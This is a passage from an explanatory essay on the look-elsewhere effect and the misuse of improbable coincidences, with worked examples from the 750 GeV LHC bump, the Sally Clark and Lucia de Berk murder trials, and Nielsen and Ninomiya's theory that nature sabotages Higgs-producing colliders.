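Here max q is the height of the highest peak. Physicists fit s properties of the signal at each mass. Usually they fit only its strength, so s is 1 and the square root of q(m) is the local significance in sigma. χ²ₛ is the sum of the squares of s independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At a single mass, q varies by chance in the same way, so P(χ²ₛ > c) is the local p-value. N(c) is the number of times the curve rises through the level c within the range, and the angle brackets mean its average over many experiments without a signal.

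If the curve is above c anywhere, it either started above c or rose through it at least once. The probability of at least one such crossing can't exceed the average number of crossings, because repeat crossings by the same curve add to the average but not to the probability.

High crossings are too rare to count in a manageable number of simulations, but low ones are common. When s = 1, Davies's result implies that the average falls with c in a known way, so one can count crossings at a low level c₀ and scale down:

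⟨N(c)⟩ = ⟨N(c₀)⟩ × e^(−(c − c₀)/2)

Gross and Vitells simulated 100 searches without a signal and found an average of 4.34 crossings at c₀ = 0.5. If the real search then finds a local excess of 4 sigma, c is 16, and the average number of crossings at that level is 4.34 × e^(−7.75), or 0.00187. Adding the local p-value of 0.00006 gives a global p-value of 0.00193. Both p-values count deficits as well as excesses, so they should be halved if only an excess would look like a particle. Halving gives a global p-value of about 1 in 1,000, or 3.1 sigma, and a local p-value of 1 in 32,000, so the trials factor is about 30.

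A stronger excess has a larger trials factor. For s = 1, the trials factor is roughly 1 + 1.25 × R × Z, where Z is the local significance and R is the effective number of independent regions, about 5.6 in this example. The trials factor exceeds R because the search also picks the best mass within each region, which gives random fluctuations more opportunities to produce an excess. Ananiev and Read (2022), in *Gaussian Process-based calculation of look-elsewhere trials factor*, note that the bound is close to the true value above about 3 sigma but can be far too high for weaker excesses. At 1 sigma, the bound on the global probability in this example is greater than 1.

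CMS used this method, counting the crossings in its own data and adding a correction for the different widths and spins it had tried. ATLAS instead simulated many experiments without a signal and recorded the most significant bump in each. On Science 2.0, Dorigo suggests quickly estimating the trials factor by dividing the range of masses by the width of the signal. For ATLAS, which searched from 200 to 2,000 GeV and found a bump 45 GeV wide, that gives 40. The reported significances imply about 370. This figure is higher partly because the trials factor grows with significance, and partly because ATLAS also searched over widths, including narrow ones that fit into the range many more times.

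The table below compares the two bumps with the 2012 discovery of the Higgs and with a later bump at 19.4 GeV, which ATLAS reported in *Search for boosted diphoton resonances in the 10 to 70 GeV mass* (2022) but did not regard as a significant deviation. Most of the trials factors are rough because the significances are rounded.

| Excess | Local significance | Global significance | Global p-value | Trials factor |
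|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, 750 GeV | 3.9 sigma | 2.1 sigma | 1 in 56 | 370 |
| CMS, 750 GeV | 3.4 sigma | 1.6 sigma | 1 in 18 | 160 |
| ATLAS, Higgs | 5.9 sigma | 5.1 sigma | 1 in 5.9 million | 100 |
| ATLAS, 19.4 GeV | 3.1 sigma | 1.5 sigma | 1 in 15 | 70 |

### Spreading the prior over the search range

Bayes' rule includes the same correction automatically. At 3.9 sigma, the likelihood ratio at the peak is e^(3.9²/2), or about 2,000 to 1. But that ratio is for a hypothesis tailored to the data, in which the particle has exactly the mass, width and strength that fit best. If a theory allowed a particle anywhere in the range, its prior had to be divided among all the possible masses before the data came in.

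Bayer and Seljak (2020), in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, express this as a formula for how much a single peak contributes to the Bayes factor:

contribution = (likelihood ratio at the peak) × (posterior volume / prior volume)

The prior volume is the range of masses and other properties that the theory allowed beforehand, and the posterior volume is roughly the part of that range that the data leave open. Bayer and Seljak equate the trials factor with the number of posterior volumes that fit into the prior volume, leaving out the signal's strength. Strength carries a separate, much smaller penalty, a factor of about 1.6 at 3.9 sigma. For the ATLAS bump, dividing 2,000 by 370 and by 1.6 leaves a Bayes factor of about 3.5. Someone who had put the odds of such a particle at 1 to 100 should have raised them to about 1 to 29.

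Unlike the hypothesis that a demon wanted a particular sequence of coin tosses, the particle hypothesis keeps a little support, because its likelihood ratio is larger than the number of places where the signal could have appeared.

The CMS excess added to the evidence without requiring the prior to be divided among possible masses again, because ATLAS had already reported a bump at 750 GeV. The original 2.6 sigma excess at CMS could multiply the odds by at most e^(2.6²/2), or 29, which combined with the ATLAS factor gives about 100. That would raise odds of 1 to 100 to even, but odds of 1 to 10,000 only to 1 to 100. Physicists who disagreed about the bump could therefore agree about the data and differ only in how likely they had thought such a particle was beforehand.

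The penalty for strength is open to dispute. Bayer and Seljak base the prior range for the signal's strength on the observed value, and they acknowledge that a strict Bayesian might not accept a prior chosen after seeing the data. They reply that a scientist open to a signal of any size can't exclude the observed one, and has no reason to make the range much wider. A wider range would lower the Bayes factor below 3.5.

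### Does a firm expectation remove the correction?

If a theory predicts a particle at one particular mass, physicists need to search only there, and the local p-value needs no correction. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) gives the example of Higgs particles produced in pairs. The standard theory already predicts this, so physicists often accept 3 sigma as evidence for it. An arbitrary new particle at an arbitrary mass is much less plausible beforehand, so the threshold is stricter. Physicists state these thresholds as p-values, but Grosso and colleagues say the difference between them is a judgement about priors.

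This case differs from a firm expectation that a particle exists somewhere. Most physicists expected the Higgs before 2012, but the theory did not fix its mass. Suppose someone is certain that a new particle exists somewhere in the ATLAS range, divides the probability equally among 370 places, and finds that the data outside the bump favour none of them. The bump then raises the probability that the particle is at 750 GeV from 1 in 370 to about 78%. Had this person instead given even odds to a particle at 750 GeV and no particle at all, the bump would have raised the probability of the particle to 99.9%. The first figure is lower because a particle that certainly exists could still be at one of the other 369 places, with the bump due to chance.

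Earlier results can also narrow the range. Before the Higgs search at the Large Hadron Collider, experiments at an older collider had excluded masses below 114.4 GeV with 95% confidence. Leaving those masses out would have reduced the trials factor. Grosso and colleagues would keep them in, because most physicists would still have wanted to claim a discovery if a strong signal had appeared there. A prior can instead assign an excluded region a small share of the probability, so that a signal there has to be stronger to be convincing.

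### How much counts as elsewhere?

ATLAS corrected for the masses and widths covered in one search, but ATLAS and CMS physicists also ran many other searches. *Physics at the LHC Run-2 and Beyond* (2016) mentions the further trials factor from these searches and calls a "truly global significance" hard or impossible to estimate thoroughly.

The number of searches could have been large enough to explain the coincidence between the two experiments. In December 2015, ATLAS reported a global significance of 2.0 sigma, assuming a narrow bump, and CMS reported a local significance of 2.6 sigma. Combining these by Fisher's standard method gives 3.1 sigma, or about 1 in 930, which supports the theorists who put the joint significance above 3 sigma. But ATLAS once ran a general search that sorted collisions into hundreds of classes and analysed 686 of them. If both experiments carried out that many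 independent searches, the probability that at least one would produce so good a match by chance is slightly more than half.

Physicists have worried about this for decades. Grosso and colleagues describe a 1968 survey in which Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone should produce about three 4-sigma bumps and more than a hundred 3-sigma ones every year, but a 5-sigma bump only once in 35 years. Rosenfeld advised theorists to wait for nearly 5 sigma, and 5 sigma later became the usual threshold for a discovery. Another physicist of the period wrote a program that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones with no signal. The first experimenter to use it judged two of the simulated histograms significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

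The look-elsewhere correction depends on how many searches were run, so a 3-sigma bump may be noteworthy to the student who ran one search and unremarkable to the head of the experiment, who knows of hundreds. Yet whether a colleague looked for something else has no bearing on whether there is a particle at 750 GeV. By Bayes' rule, the student and the head should give this particle the same odds if they began with the same prior. The head also knows that a bump of this size was likely to turn up in some search, so its appearance is no reason to think that something unusual must have happened. Setting a high threshold for every search is a rough substitute for giving most new particles a low prior.

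### Failures without a search range

ATLAS could calculate a trials factor because it had a definite range of masses and widths. CMS settled its rules for selecting photon pairs before looking at their masses in the search region. Nobody made a comparable list of the failures that would have looked like interference from the future.

The probability given to an event depends on which other events one puts in the same class. In 2009, for example, the Bulgarian lottery drew the same winning numbers twice running. Decision Science News reported an estimate of just over 1% for the chance of this happening somewhere in the world in 50 years, but with 400 draws a week and 14 million possible combinations in each, the chance is about 7%. A repeat a month or a year later would also have surprised people. If any repeat within 50 years counts, the chance is about 62% in a single lottery of that size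 with two draws a week.

When a machine fails, the look-elsewhere calculation has to include other projects that could have failed. Suppose that 100 large scientific projects each have a 1% chance of a spectacular failure. The chance that at least one fails is then 63%, so the failure gives little support to a theory invented afterwards about why nature opposes that project. The 2008 accident is better evidence for Nielsen and Ninomiya's theory, because they had already singled out machines that make Higgs particles in 2007. The American collider was cancelled before they proposed the theory, so the other projects still count in that case.

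A theory that names the machine may still leave open which mishaps count. "Bad luck" could mean an explosion, a fire, a budget cut, a lawsuit or a strike. Suppose again that a new collider has a one in ten chance of an early breakdown for ordinary reasons, and add five other kinds of mishap with a 5% chance each. The chance of at least one of the six is about 30%. If a theory makes some mishap certain but leaves the relative chances of the six kinds unchanged, a breakdown supports it by a factor of about 3.3. The factor would be ten if the theory had predicted a breakdown specifically.

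The length of the wait matters too. Grosso and colleagues discuss a "look-elsewhen" effect in particle searches, where a bump may cross the threshold and later fall back below it. The effect is small there because each new look at the data includes all the old data. Mishaps are different because each year brings a new risk. A machine with a 5% chance of a serious stoppage each year has a 64% chance of at least one in 20 years.

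After the bump disappeared, Dorigo complained in Science 2.0's *So, by now we all know it* that theorists have an explanation for everything in the drawer. The 500 papers support his complaint. Many existing theories allowed a heavy particle that decays into two photons, and theorists could have adjusted most of them to fit a bump at 620 GeV instead. Someone could likewise explain a failed collider by proposing that nature prevents high energies, large magnets or tunnels under Switzerland, and each proposal would make the failure likely.

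The number of rival theories does not change the likelihood ratio between Nielsen and Ninomiya's theory and chance. But it does matter to people who hear of a strange theory only because it seems to have come true. If 1,000 physicists each publish a strange prediction with a 1% chance of coming true by luck, about ten will be right, and newspapers will probably report on those ten. The same problem affects coincidences gathered after the event, such as those whose probabilities Nielsen multiplied together.

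Rosenfeld advised experimenters to treat a bump below about 5 sigma as only a call to repeat the experiment. The 2015 bump gave ATLAS and CMS an exact mass to check, so in 2016 they could test that mass without correcting for the look-elsewhere effect. A failure can set up the same kind of test only if someone uses it to specify, before the next machine runs, which machines are at risk, what counts as a failure and how long to wait for one.

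## Two criminal trials in which a series of deaths was called too improbable for chance

More data settled the question of the 750 GeV bump, but a criminal court usually has only the events that first aroused suspicion. Courts in England in 1999 and the Netherlands in 2003 each convicted a woman of murder after experts had multiplied small probabilities together to get a tiny one. Other judges later cleared both women. As with the colliders, there might have been nothing to explain but bad luck, because the deaths might all have been natural.

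### Sally Clark and 1 in 73 million

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost her son Christopher at 11 weeks in December 1996 and her son Harry at 8 weeks in January 1998. A pathologist attributed Christopher's death to a chest infection, but changed his mind after Harry died. In November 1999 a jury convicted Clark of murdering both boys, by ten votes to two.

At the trial, the paediatrician Roy Meadow gave evidence about cot deaths, which are sudden deaths of babies for which doctors can find no cause. The Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003) sets out his calculation. A government-funded study had put the risk of a cot death at 1 in 8,543 in families like the Clarks, where nobody smoked, someone earned a wage and the mother was not especially young. Meadow squared this figure:

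(1/8,543) × (1/8,543) = 1/72,982,849

He told the jury that two such deaths in one family would happen by chance about once a century in Britain. He compared this to backing an 80 to 1 outsider in the Grand National horse race and winning four years in a row.

Multiplying the separate probabilities is reasonable for horse races held a year apart with different winners. But brothers share parents and a home, so the product rule requires the probability of a second cot death given the first. The study's text warned that its figures left out other factors that might run in families, but the jury saw only the table. Professor Berry, one of the study's editors, testified that simply squaring the figure was wrong.

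Deaths in a family can be linked even if one doesn't cause another. Suppose one family in 1,000 carries an inherited condition that gives each baby a 1 in 20 risk of cot death, while babies in all other families have a risk of about 1 in 15,000. The average risk is still about 1 in 8,543. But a first death makes it 43% likely that the family has the condition, so the next baby's risk is about 1 in 47. The probability of two deaths is then about 1 in 400,000, more than 180 times Meadow's figure.

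Using data from the same study, the mathematician Ray Hill estimated that a baby whose sibling has died a cot death is 10 to 22 times as likely as average to die the same way (Joyce 2002, *Beyond reasonable doubt*). The average risk was 1 in 1,303, so the risk to such a baby is between 1 in 130 and 1 in 60. Joyce takes 1 in 100 as a round figure, which puts the probability of two cot deaths in an average family at about 1 in 130,000.

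Hill's multiplier is uncertain, partly because it depends on which deaths count. Lawyers for Australia's Folbigg Inquiry, which re-examined another mother's convictions, cited a report on 5,000 babies in a British programme for families that had already had a cot death. Thirty-five of the babies died unexpectedly, or 1 in 143, close to Hill's range. But the report finally classed only eight as true cot deaths, or 1 in 625, about twice the average risk.

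### The probability of a double murder

Correcting for the link between siblings would not have been enough to keep the jury from being misled. If Hill's multiplier also holds for families like the Clarks, it changes 1 in 73 million to between 1 in 7.3 million and 1 in 3.3 million, which still sounds damning. But double murders are very rare too, and Meadow did not account for that in his figure.

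Official figures suggested that mothers in England and Wales killed fewer than 30 of their children a year. With 650,000 births a year, the rate was at most about 1 in 21,700. Cosmos reported that, by Hill's figures, a baby was about 17 times as likely to die of cot death as by homicide. There were hardly any statistics on double murders, so Joyce assumes their rate was a tenth of the rate for single murders, or 1 in 217,000, and thinks even this is almost certainly too high.

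On these estimates, of ten million families with two children each, 77 would lose both children to cot death and 46 would lose both to murder. If we know only that a mother is in one of these 123 families, the probability that she is innocent is 63%. Giving 1 in 130,000 as the probability of her innocence would be the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake of treating the probability of the evidence given innocence, P(E | innocent), as the probability of innocence given the evidence, P(innocent | E). Even if Meadow's figure had been correct, it would not have shown that Clark was probably guilty. With that figure, if double murder in such families had a probability of one in a billion, 93% of the double deaths would still be cot deaths.

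The 63% depends on the estimates behind it. If the risk to a second baby is 1 in 625 instead of 1 in 100, it falls to 21%. Counting actual families avoids multiplying probabilities. Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes* describes a study of the same British programme, which Clark had joined before Harry died. The researchers identified 18 families with two cot deaths and two in which both deaths were probably homicides, a ratio of 9 to 1. They could have misclassified some of these deaths, since a smothered baby's death may look like a cot death, but only many such mistakes would reverse the ratio.

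The same study included one family with three cot deaths and another with three killings. Two American pathologists had written that a third cot death in a family was impossible and that such a case was homicide. A note printed with Hill's *Multiple sudden infant deaths* points out that they gave no data for this claim.

Clark's prosecutors also argued that the two deaths were too similar to be a coincidence. For example, the babies were about the same age when they died, and their father was out on the night Christopher died and due to travel the day after Harry died. The Court of Appeal was not persuaded, because babies are most vulnerable in their first weeks and in ordinary family life "some imprecise similarity of this kind could always be found". Nobody had specified beforehand which similarities would count, so this was another search with no definite range.

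The court quashed the convictions in January 2003, mainly because the pathologist had not disclosed tests showing bacteria in Harry's spinal fluid, which suggested that an infection might have killed him. The judges added that the statistics alone would probably have been reason enough. They also noted that the figure of 1 in 73 million applied only to two cot deaths, so it was irrelevant to one boy's death if jurors decided that the other had died of something else.

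### Lucia de Berk and 1 in 342 million

Lucia de Berk was a nurse at a children's hospital in The Hague, where an unusual share of the emergencies happened while she was on duty. In March 2003 a court sentenced her to life imprisonment for four murders and three attempted murders. Henk Elffers, a law psychologist, had calculated how likely chance was to produce her record. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) explain his method in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case*. Two of them had been expert witnesses for the defence.

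Elffers assumed that an incident, meaning an emergency in which a patient needed resuscitation, was equally likely in every shift on a ward, whoever was working. De Berk had worked 142 of the 1,029 shifts at the children's hospital, and all eight incidents fell in those shifts. On that assumption, the probability that the first incident would fall in one of her shifts was 142/1,029, the probability for the second was 141/1,028, and so on. The product of the eight fractions is about 1 in 9 million. Elffers did similar calculations for two wards at the Red Cross Hospital, where De Berk had worked earlier.

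| Ward | All shifts | Her shifts | All incidents | Incidents in her shifts | Probability of at least that many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 | 1 in 9 million |
| Red Cross, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 73 |
| Red Cross, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 | 1 in 14 |

The children's ward had 27 nurses, any of whom might have attracted suspicion, so Elffers multiplied the first probability by 27, making it 1 in 335,000. He then multiplied the three probabilities together and got 1 in 342 million.

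The probabilities for the separate wards are p-values, and multiplying them does not give another p-value, even if the wards are independent. Meester and colleagues imagine a nurse with a typical record on each of 100 wards. Her p-value is about one half on every ward, so the product is about 1 in 10³⁰, although nothing unusual has happened. The product is the probability of reaching a nurse's count on every ward. A combined p-value must also include other results that would have looked as bad overall, such as more incidents on one ward and fewer on another.

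Fisher's method for combining p-values allows for this, and changes Elffers's result to about 1 in 1.6 million. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado (2021), in *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases*, give 1 in 1,000, but that doesn't follow from the three p-values Elffers used. Another method is to combine the wards' data before calculating anything. De Berk then worked 201 of the 1,734 shifts, and 14 of the 27 incidents occurred during them. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, calculate a probability of 1 in 3.8 million for 14 or more incidents in her shifts, without a trials factor.

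Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong next drop the assumption that every nurse has the same rate of incidents. An incident starts with a call to a doctor, and some nurses call sooner than others. Nurses also told them that dying patients tend to die when a nurse they feel comfortable with is on duty. More patients die at night, so a nurse's rate also depends on which shifts they work.

In their model, each nurse's incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare events, and the nurses' underlying rates follow an exponential distribution. If m is the average number of incidents for someone working that many shifts, the probability of k or more is

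[m / (1 + m)]^k

For 201 shifts, m is 201 × 27/1,734, or 3.13. The probability of 14 or more incidents is therefore (3.13/4.13)¹⁴, or about 1 in 49.

Part of the drop from 1 in 3.8 million arises because Elffers's method treats the total number of incidents as fixed, whereas the Poisson model lets it vary. With identical nurses, the Poisson model gives about 1 in 183,000, so differences between nurses account for the remaining factor of about 3,800.

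Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong call the variation they assume modest, but this is debatable, because in a third of all pairs of nurses, one would have at least five times the other's rate. If the rates followed a gamma distribution and varied half as much around the average, the probability would be about 1 in 700. Nobody had measured how much nurses' rates differ, so the result of 1 in 49 mainly shows how much Elffers's figure depended on assuming that they don't.

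All these figures rely on Elffers's data, which contained mistakes. According to Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, the people who compiled the children's hospital's figures worked in a great hurry and were already convinced they were dealing with a serial killer. Some medical experts classed incidents as inexplicable, and hence suspicious, because de Berk had been present. Other incidents were left out because they seemed to have an explanation. One incident first attributed to de Berk was no longer counted as an incident after it turned out to have happened during her holiday.

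If people are more likely to call an event suspicious when the suspect was on duty, a count of suspicious events will show that she was often on duty, even if she is innocent. A few such errors can change the probability greatly. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong calculate that four forgotten incidents in the 887 shifts de Berk did not work at the children's hospital would change the probability from 1 in 9 million to 1 in 30,000. Eight would change it to about 1 in 1,900. Moving one of the original eight incidents to somebody else's shift would change it to about 1 in 169,000.

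The philosopher Ton Derksen proposed revised data for all three wards, on which the model with differing nurses gives a probability of 1 in 9. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong decided not to rely on this because Derksen had removed incidents that the court did not hold de Berk responsible for, which makes no sense when testing whether she had too many incidents.

The incidents at the children's hospital drew attention to de Berk, so they could not also serve as an independent test of the suspicion. Elffers's factor of 27 was meant to correct for this, but Meester and colleagues object that it was arbitrary to limit the correction to one ward, because a similar cluster on another ward, or in another Dutch hospital, would also have led to an investigation. Elffers also assumed that eight incidents was unusually many for the ward. The ward had none the year before, but it had more than eight the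 year before that, when it had a different name.

Meester and colleagues therefore discard the children's hospital data and test the suspicion on the Red Cross data alone. They also correct the number of shifts de Berk worked on ward 41 from one to three. By their count, she worked 61 of 675 shifts, and six of the 19 incidents happened during them. Their total of 675 is 30 too low because of a slip, but this makes little difference. The probability they report, 0.0038, is for exactly six incidents. The probability of six or more is 0.0045, or 1 in 220.

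This still ignores a difference between the wards. Ward 42 had 14 incidents in 339 shifts, while ward 41 had five in about as many. De Berk worked almost entirely on ward 42, so any nurse with her roster would have seen more incidents than average. Keeping the wards separate gives a probability of 0.022, or 1 in 45.

The two recomputations reach nearly the same figure by correcting different errors. Meester and colleagues exclude the data that aroused the suspicion but still treat the nurses as identical, while Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong allow for differences between nurses but include those data. Making both corrections, by using the exponential distribution for the Red Cross wards alone, gives a probability of about 1 in 8.

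### From an unusual record to a verdict

Elffers himself warned the court that ruling out chance would not prove murder. De Berk might have been a bad nurse or had harder shifts than her colleagues, or someone might have set her up. A low p-value on the chance hypothesis doesn't help to choose between these explanations and murder.

The prosecutor's fallacy also arose in this case. Meester and colleagues find the wording of the 2003 verdict ambiguous, but say the appeal court certainly committed the fallacy while two of them were testifying. Suppose one nurse in 100,000 is a serial killer, and one innocent nurse in 49 has a record like de Berk's. Then among 100,000 nurses, about 2,000 innocent ones have such a record, along with at most one killer. If the correct figure had been 1 in 342 million instead of 1 in 49, the odds of guilt could have been as high as 3,400 to 1. That would have been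 strong evidence, but someone who commits the fallacy would put the odds 100,000 times higher, at about 342 million to 1.

The econometrician Aart de Vos started from the same prior of one in 100,000 and tried to include the other evidence. He used likelihood ratios of 7,000 for the incidents, 50 for toxic substances in two patients' blood, 5 for a diary entry about a compulsion and 1/2 for the fact that de Berk never confessed. Multiplying these by the prior gives odds of 8.75 to 1, or a 90% probability of guilt. Meester and colleagues object that de Vos guessed the ratios and assumed they were independent. But his calculation shows how much the result depended on the toxicology, which later investigation discredited. Replacing the 50 with 1 lowers the probability of guilt to 15%.

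The appeal court convicted de Berk again in 2004, of seven murders and three attempted murders, and said that statistical calculation had played no part. Yet the judges found one or two killings proved by medical evidence and accepted the rest partly because so many incidents in her shifts still seemed too improbable to be chance. A court acquitted de Berk at a retrial in 2010.

### When statistics can help a court

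Courts should not ignore such patterns. A doctor or nurse who kills may leave no clear trace on any one patient, and an excess of deaths may be the first or only sign. An inquiry into Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered his patients, blamed health administrators for not noticing sooner. Judges and jurors will also react to a striking run of deaths whether or not anyone tells them how improbable it is. An explicit calculation at least has assumptions that the defence can attack, as Elffers's critics eventually did.

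Even in de Berk's case, the Red Cross data had some value as evidence. Meester and colleagues calculate a likelihood ratio of between 25 and 91 in favour of her having a higher rate of incidents than other nurses, depending on how one estimates the normal rate. They call these ratios "uneasily high", but they chose the higher rate to fit her record, so the ratios are the largest the data allow. Unlike p-values, likelihood ratios from independent records can be multiplied. If investigators had fixed the suspected rate beforehand and then found a ratio of 50 at each of three further hospitals, the combined ratio would be 125,000. That would outweigh a prior of one in 100,000, but it would not distinguish murder from harder shifts or poor nursing.

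The Royal Statistical Society's report *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), which Gill co-wrote, advises investigators on how to gather evidence strong enough to support such a conclusion. It recommends that they consult independent statisticians, look for other causes of a cluster of deaths, and not tell the experts who decide which deaths are suspicious who was on duty. In de Berk's case, that would have kept her presence from influencing which incidents counted. The experts would also need to review every death and emergency in the period, including those in other nurses' shifts.

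The same issues arise in the continuing dispute over Lucy Letby, an English neonatal nurse convicted of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. Critics quoted by Private Eye object to a chart that showed her on duty at all 25 incidents it covered. The prosecution also relied on medical and other evidence, and neither side called a statistical expert at the trial. The Court of Appeal refused her permission to appeal in July 2024 (*Lucy Letby v R*). The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS statement on the statistical aspects of the Lucy Letby case* acknowledges concerns among statisticians without taking a position on the verdicts. A public inquiry into failings at the hospital reported in September 2026. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can refer cases back to the appeal courts, is reviewing the convictions. Its *Chair’s statement on Lucy Letby application review*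 (2026) confirms the review and says that guilt is a matter for the courts. In July 2026 the commission directed the Metropolitan Police to make inquiries about one aspect of the original investigation. According to Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at*, the police opened a formal investigation on 21 August, which is continuing.

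## A theory that predicted bad luck for machines making Higgs particles

The investigators in The Hague began with a striking run of incidents and then looked for someone to blame. Nielsen and Ninomiya, at least in the case of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), published their theory before the machine broke down. But CERN repaired the collider and ran it until June 2026, and the theory has to fit that too.

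### How a history gets its probability

Physicists can state the laws of motion in two equivalent ways. They can start from the state of the world at a single moment and calculate what follows. Or, as the physicist Sean Carroll (2009) explains in *Spooky Signals from the Future Telling Us to Cancel the LHC!*, they can assign a number called the action to every conceivable history, from beginning to end. The history that obeys the laws is the one with the smallest action. For a thrown ball, a history is a path through the air, and the action is the ball's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the flight.

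In quantum mechanics, every history contributes to the outcome. Under the physicist Richard Feynman's rule, a history with action S contributes e^(iS), where i is the square root of −1 and S is in units of Planck's constant divided by 2π. One can picture this contribution as an arrow of length 1 whose direction depends on S. Histories close to the one with the smallest action have nearly the same S, so their arrows point in nearly the same direction and add up. The arrows of other histories point in every direction and cancel, which is why a ball seems to follow a single path.

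In Feynman's rule S is an ordinary real number. Nielsen and Ninomiya allow it an imaginary part as well:

S = S_R + iS_I

Since i × i = −1, the contribution of a history becomes

e^(iS) = e^(iS_R) × e^(−S_I)

The first factor is still an arrow of length 1, but the second stretches or shrinks it. Probability in quantum mechanics goes with the square of the length, so each history gets a weight of

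e^(−2S_I)

Adding 1 to S_I makes a history about 7.4 times less probable. Carroll could find no real justification for the imaginary part, though he saw nothing wrong with trying it. Nielsen argues in *Initial Condition Model from Imaginary Part of Action and the Information Loss* that the usual theory makes the stronger assumption. The contributions are complex numbers anyway, and he sees no reason why they should all have a length of exactly 1.

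S_I is a total over the whole of history, including the future. In the usual theory, predictions are the same whether one sums the action up to the moment of measurement or to the end of time. They differ when the action has an imaginary part, and Nielsen acknowledges that including the future is a further assumption. Nagao and Nielsen (2017), in *Complex action suggests future-included theory*, reply that leaving the future out is worse. If only the past counted, one history could have the lower S_I up to today and another the lower S_I up to a later date. People living at the two dates would then disagree about what had already happened.

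Now suppose that every Higgs particle adds the same amount to S_I. Each one then multiplies the weight of a history by the same factor C, which is less than 1, and N of them multiply it by C^N:

P(history in which the machine works) / P(history in which it does not) ≈ C^N

This is the ratio before allowing for the ordinary chances of success and failure. If f is the probability that the machine fails for ordinary reasons, the probability of failure on the bad-luck theory is

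f / [f + (1 − f) × C^N]

For example, if a machine would normally have a 0.1% chance of failing, and the Higgs particles it would make reduce the weight of a history by a factor of a million, its chance of failing rises to 99.9%.

The theory adds no new force, and each history still obeys the usual laws of motion, so any collider failure has an ordinary cause, such as a bad connection or a vote in Congress. The relative chances of different kinds of failure stay the same, because the weight depends only on how many Higgs particles the history contains. The only sign of anything odd would be that such machines failed more often than expected.

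Nielsen wrote in 2009, about machines that make Higgs particles, that "one can say our model predicts miracles". He meant events that look as if someone had arranged them for a purpose, and he called the unlucky ones "anti-miracles". Carroll considers the talk of signals from the future a distraction, at least in classical physics, where the present state of the world already determines what comes later. On this theory, countless particles would start out in positions that happen to lead to a broken collider.

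It is less clear why such miracles wouldn't happen all the time. Nielsen's main answer is that one set of initial conditions has to serve all of history. He compares the universe to a skier on frictionless skis who wants as many beautiful views as possible but can choose only where to start and how fast. The start that gives the best trip overall will rarely give the best view at any one moment. The universe has lasted about 100 million human lifetimes, and Nielsen expects its earliest moments to have had by far the most influence on S_I. That would leave only weak effects today. It also makes C very hard to calculate, so he could later revise its value without changing the rest of the theory.

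### Why only the Higgs?

The simplest version of the theory was already false in 2007. In this version, a particle's contribution to S_I is proportional to the time that passes for the particle itself. No time passes for a photon, so photons contribute nothing. For a slow particle that is never created or destroyed, time passes as it does on a wall clock, so the particle adds the same amount to every history and makes no difference. These two cases cover nearly all of daily life. But time slows down for a particle moving close to the speed of light, so an accelerator changes S_I by keeping its particles moving fast. If this version were true, every large accelerator might have had bad luck.

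The ISR (Intersecting Storage Rings), a CERN machine that kept fast protons circulating for long periods, clearly hadn't had such bad luck. Nielsen and Ninomiya raised this problem themselves, and wrote that they needed "to rescue our model from being already falsified".

Their solution differs for matter and for forces. For particles of matter, such as electrons and quarks, every term in the action contains the particle's field to the second power. The equations of motion then make these terms add up to zero, including any imaginary part. This doesn't work for the fields that carry forces, so Nielsen and Ninomiya assumed the existence of magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with only one magnetic pole. They argued that monopoles would rule out an imaginary part for these fields, and called the assumption a "very mild speculation".

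Neither argument applies to the Higgs. It isn't a force carrier in the relevant sense, and its action includes a term in the fourth power of the field, so the total doesn't vanish. Physicists don't know why the Higgs mass is so small compared with the natural scale of gravity, and Nielsen later added that he saw no reason for the imaginary part of its mass term to be small as well. If it isn't small, it exceeds every other contribution to S_I today by a factor of about 10³⁴.

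The theory also leaves open whether Higgs particles raise or lower S_I. If they lowered it, C would be greater than 1, and machines that make them would have remarkably good luck. Nielsen and Ninomiya chose the version that predicts bad luck because they reasoned that otherwise the universe should already be full of Higgs particles.

Earlier, an MIT physicist compared the theory to a law of nature against the Chicago Cubs. The comparison is only partly fair. Nielsen and Ninomiya singled out the Higgs for reasons that come from the equations of particle physics, and nobody has such a reason for singling out a baseball team. But they also knew which machines had worked and which had not. They exempted other particles because the ISR had succeeded, and they knew that Congress had cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC). Their *Complex Action, Prearrangement for Future and Higgs Broadening*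 (2007) even considers what the cancellation might reveal about which event was unwanted, whether the production of Higgs particles or, for example, the destruction of protons and neutrons.

Another objection, which Nielsen credits the physicist John Ellis with pressing, is that the theory ought to have suppressed cosmic rays too, since they have struck the atmosphere with enough energy to make Higgs particles for billions of years. The Higgs particles they make multiply the weights of histories with and without the LHC by the same factor, which cancels, so they don't make the LHC's contribution negligible. *Remarkable Relation from Minimal Imaginary Action Model* (Nielsen 2010) replies to Ellis that some cosmic rays may be impossible to avoid without making something worse elsewhere in history. Nielsen also notes that cosmic rays become scarcer more quickly above a certain energy, known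 as the "knee", and calls this a victory for the theory. But by his own figures the knee is at about ten times the energy at which Higgs production becomes effective, and rays above it still arrive. He also mentions astronomers' ordinary explanation for the knee, which is that exploding stars can't accelerate protons much beyond that energy.

Each added assumption keeps the theory consistent with what physicists had already observed, but lowers its prior probability. A complex action has to exist and have almost no effect except in the Higgs field, where it must have the right sign. Carroll complained that Nielsen and Ninomiya had "invoked the tooth fairy twice", first for the imaginary action and then for its convenient form. He put the theory's prior, r, at less than one in a million.

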